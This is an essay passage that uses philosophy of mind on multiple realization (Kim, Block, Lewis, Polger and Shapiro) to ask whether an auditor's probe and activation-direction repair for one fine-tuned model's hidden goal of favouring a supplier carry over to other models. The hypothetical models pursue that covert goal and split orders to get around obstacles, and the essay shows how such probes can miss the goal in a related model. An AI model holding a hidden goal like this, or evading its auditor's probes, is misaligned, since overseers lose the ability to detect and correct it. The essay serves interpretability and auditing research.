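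The auditor's claim about the repair could have the same flaw. Suppose the auditor claims that removing v stops any model with the Alder goal from favouring Alder, and has confirmed this 1,000 times, always in A. If B's goal works differently, those successes don't support the claim about B, just as tests on jadeite don't support a claim about nephrite.

Kim's argument is about what makes something a scientific kind, as well as about evidence. He holds that science groups things by their causal powers, and that an instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If human and Martian pains have realizers with different causal powers, they belong to different scientific kinds. Random sharp pains may cause anxiety in humans because of how human brains are wired, but this is no reason to expect the same of Martians.

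Findings about other shared roles are often similarly limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Klein pointed out that few discoveries about brittle steel hold for brittle glass. He concluded that a science should give up kinds like "brittle" if findings don't carry over between their realizers. But he disagreed with Kim that all explanation has to use kinds as narrow as brittle steel, because scientists also explain things with idealised models that no real material fits exactly.

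In place of one reduction of psychology to physics, Kim proposes local reductions, each limited to one type of structure. Their laws have the form

S → (M ↔ P)

which reads: if a system has structure S, then it has mental state M exactly when it has physical state P. A probe with a stated scope is a claim of this form, such as "if a model is a fine-tune of A's base model, it has the Alder goal exactly when v·h is above 1.5".

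"Exactly when" is a strong condition. If A also had a backup mechanism that favoured Alder without using v, the probe would miss it and the repair would fail even in A. Kim allows for such cases by letting P stand for "one of several physical states". The maze network seems to be such a case, since moving the real cheese redirected it better than changing its 11 cheese channels did.

On Kim's view, the auditor can't assume that B will split its orders, because A does so through its own mechanism. The auditor also can't assume that the probe or the repair will work in B. Suppose each model has 512 activations in the layer and B represents the goal along a direction w, unrelated to v. The cosine between v and w is typically about 0.04. If the goal has strength 3 along w, A's probe reads about 0.13 and doesn't flag it. Removing v from B's activations reduces the strength along w only from 3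 to about 2.99, so B still favours Alder.

Failures like these don't prove that the two goals are different kinds, though. Kim considers the objection that even emeralds could be described as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds", and replies that this combination is harmless because the two groups are similar in the ways that matter. A network and a rotated copy of it are like these two groups of emeralds. If B has A's mechanism in rotated coordinates, the auditor can rotate v to match and then use both the probe and the repair.

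The argument therefore applies to networks only if their mechanisms differ by more than a change of coordinates, and the evidence for that is mixed. The features of separately trained Pythia models carried over only partly after a rotation. Li and colleagues' result supports Kim more strongly, because a repair based on one fine-tune's direction made another fine-tune of the same base model more misaligned.

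*Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* (Block, 1996) accepts much of Kim's logic but denies that the realizers of mental states differ as much as jade's two minerals do. Block's example of a kind that does fit Kim's argument is sleep-inducing drugs. Suppose we test many such drugs, find that they all cause cancer, and then learn that they were all secobarbital. We shouldn't expect diazepam, another sleep-inducing drug, to cause cancer too, because it puts people to sleep in a different way.

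Block argues that thinking is different because the laws of nature greatly restrict what can do it. He calls this the *Disney principle*, since teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films but not in the real world. Evolution, learning and design then favour similar solutions within these restrictions. For example, eyes that evolved separately all have to carry light to a sensitive surface without losing the information in it. Block expects more similarity in how such things are designed than in what they are made of, because evolution selects for function, not material.

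Training may play a similar part for networks. It rewards a model for finding ways around obstacles, so this ability is likely to carry over from A to B. But training does little to determine which direction in the activations represents Alder, so even if Block is right, we have little reason to expect A's probe to work on B. Wilam's two coding models fit this pattern, since they agreed more on content than on processing.

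Another objection to Kim is that his view implies that pains have nothing in common. Kim answers that they share the pattern of causes and effects that the functionalist describes, and that a functionalist shouldn't expect more. Like "jade", "pain" may be a useful concept that doesn't correspond to one kind in nature. So an auditor could report that A and B both have the Alder goal, as long as no reader takes this as evidence that A and B share a mechanism.

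### Whose goal? Lewis's populations

David Lewis tried to combine the two approaches. In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980), he imagined two people in pain. A Martian reacts to injury as we do, but the state that plays the role of pain in him is the inflation of cavities in his feet. A madman is a human who has the brain state we have when in pain, but it makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. Typing pain by role alone leaves out the madman, and identifying it with the human brain state leaves out the Martian.

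On Lewis's account, someone is in pain if they are in the state that fills the role of pain in the appropriate population. The madman is in pain because his state fills that role in most humans, and the Martian is in pain because his state fills that role in Martians. In an earlier review, Lewis compared such claims to lottery results. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" contradict each other unless we add "this week" and "last week".

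*David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) explains that Lewis used four criteria to choose the population. It might be us, since "pain" is our word; it might be one that the individual belongs to; it might be one in which the individual isn't exceptional; and it might be a natural kind, such as a species. An ordinary human meets all four criteria. The Martian fails only the first, and the madman fails the third. Lewis extended the account to beliefs and desires in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, so it should cover goals too.

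An AI model can also be "mad" in this sense. Suppose C is another fine-tune of A's base model. A's probe reads 3 whenever Alder is on C's list of suppliers, but C always buys the cheapest item. Typing by role implies that C doesn't have the goal. On Lewis's account, C does have it if the same state makes most of the base model's descendants favour Alder. An auditor might well want to know about C, since a little more training could make the state affect C's behaviour. But that prediction needs its own evidence, because the state could also be an inactive leftover.

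For the auditor, the main question is which population A and B share:

| Population | What its members share | Evidence from networks | What the auditor can carry over from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that differ only in seed | Design, data and training procedure | Five Sokoban networks had the same kinds of planning parts, but Pythia copies used different coordinates | The general kind of mechanism to look for, but the probe and repair need new directions |
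| Fine-tunes of one base model | The base model's coordinates and much of its machinery | Three fine-tunes on bad advice shared important heads, while insecure code produced a different direction from advice | The probe and repair as first guesses, to test in B |
| Networks of one architecture | The design only | Qwen and DeepSeek processed code constructs in different layers | The experimental method |

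Members of a smaller population are likely to have more in common, but a finding about them covers fewer models. Kim accepts that even a species might be too broad. He says that if every human brain realized mental states in its own way, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's brain, but research might no longer be worth doing. Auditing could face the same problem if each training run produced its own mechanism, because the auditor would then learn nothing about other networks from studying A.

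Even models with shared ancestry may not share a realizer. Fine-tunes of Olmo were too broad a population for Li and colleagues' repair, though fine-tunes of Olmo on bad advice might be narrow enough. Whether a population mostly shares one realizer is an empirical question, which the auditor can check by trying the probe on several members before relying on it for another.

*Anesthesia by Genocide* objects that all of Lewis's criteria are extrinsic, meaning that they depend on things outside the individual. Killing enough normal humans could then end the madman's pain without changing anything in him. Likewise, if someone deleted every descendant of the base model except C, C would become typical of what was left, and its state would no longer be a goal. It's hard to believe that deleting models stored on other computers could change C's goals.

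*Of Mice and Madmen* also objects that Lewis's account allows almost any interpretation of an individual, because one member barely affects the statistics of a large population. Suppose a state makes 99 models buy from Alder and 99 others buy from a rival, Birch, and A is also in this state. A's state is the goal of buying from Alder if we group A with the first 99, and the goal of buying from Birch if we group it with the others. Either way, A is at most one exception in a hundred, so its own behaviour hardly matters.

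The obvious reply is that only some groups are natural kinds. This reply is stronger for networks than for many living things, because developers often have records of which model came from which. An auditor can use those records to group models by the shared history that would explain a shared mechanism. These groups are enough to decide where to try A's probe, but they don't explain why C's goal should depend on the models it is related to. Lewis's account is therefore more convincing as a guide to what to expect of a model than as a definition of its goals.

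### Splitting the kind, or keeping several

Polger and Shapiro defend a modest identity theory, on which multiple realization occurs but is rarer than functionalists suppose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think the main question is whether the best overall model of psychology and neuroscience makes important use of identities between mental and neural kinds, and they believe it does. When two creatures with different brains seem to share a mental state, scientists can look for a relevant feature that the brains share, treat the shared state as a useful idealisation, or split it into two kinds.

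An auditor has the same options. A and B might turn out to have the same mechanism after a rotation, in which case the goal remains one kind. The auditor might also keep "the Alder goal" as a simplification that is good enough for predicting orders.

Splitting the goal is worthwhile if the models favour Alder for different reasons. Suppose A represents Alder as the supplier its user wants, while B greatly overestimates the quality of Alder's products. They place the same orders, but if the user says they dislike Alder, A will switch suppliers and B may not. Mark Couch noted that psychologists who discover physical differences usually then look for differences in function. Here, the auditor can use the difference in mechanism to decide which question to ask B.

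Aizawa and Gillett, however, argue that scientists sometimes keep a kind that has several realizers instead of splitting it, and that the choice depends on the kind and on what their theories require. Memory research is the standard example of splitting, but Aizawa and Gillett think even that case is less straightforward than it looks.

Polger and Shapiro don't want neuroscience to replace psychology. They use the philosopher James Woodward's account of causal explanation, on which one thing causes another if a suitable change to the first would change the second. Psychologists can find such relations between mental states and behaviour, and neuroscientists can find them between brain states and behaviour, so the same event can have a good explanation of each sort.

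On this account, the auditor can answer each open question by making a different change, without reaching a single verdict on whether A and B have the same goal. To find out whether B works around obstacles, the auditor blocks its large orders. To test the probe, the auditor changes which supplier B is about to favour and checks whether v·h changes too. To test the repair, the auditor removes v from B's activations and watches what B orders. B could split its orders just as A does and still fail the other two tests.

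Ronald Endicott objects that Polger and Shapiro offer few, if any, examples of a mental state that is identical to a brain state. Baysan thinks they treat functionalists unfairly by requiring them to defend a claim about all mental kinds, while identity theorists only have to show that some identities exist. The encyclopedia replies that Polger and Shapiro have set themselves the harder task of showing that identities are part of the best overall model.

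Booth's criticism matters most for typing goals. He worries that very little separates modest identity theory from older versions of functionalism, because functionalists can accept the same account of causal explanation and allow several levels of explanation. He seems largely right about the auditor's case, since a functionalist could run the same tests on B and draw the same conclusions. Supporters of the two theories differ in what they expect before testing. Someone who thinks multiple realization is rare should be more confident that A's mechanism recurs in B.

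Williams and colleagues recommend a similar pluralism for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally. They question the assumption that every network has one true decomposition into parts. For example, sparse autoencoders often split one feature into several finer ones, depending on researchers' settings. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where scientists study organs, cells and molecules without regarding one level as the only real mechanism, whereas many researchers see the splitting as a failure to find the real features. They judge a decomposition by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

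Elliott Sober made a related point in 1999, in reply to Putnam's claim that a more general explanation is better. Sober argued that science seeks depth as well as breadth, and that no objective rule determines which matters more. Typing by role gives breadth, because it covers every model that behaves as if it had the Alder goal, and an auditor who has to warn many companies quickly may need that. An auditor who has to repair a single model needs the depth of typing by realizer, which supports claims about what will happen if someone changes a particular part.

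If several taxonomies are acceptable, people may choose whichever suits them. When the auditor reports a fault in A, B's developer could type goals by realizer and say the finding doesn't apply to B. After the auditor repairs A, the developer could type goals by role and say the same repair would work in B. Each statement sounds reasonable by itself, but the two rely on different taxonomies.

Pluralism doesn't have to allow this, because the question being asked limits which taxonomies are suitable. Whether a repair to A's activations will work in B depends on B's activations, so a classification that ignores mechanisms can't support the developer's second statement. The first statement is also unsupported if it means that B doesn't have the fault, since different mechanisms can produce the same purchases. The auditor can prevent the switch by stating, before testing B, which change each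 claim is about and what result would refute it.
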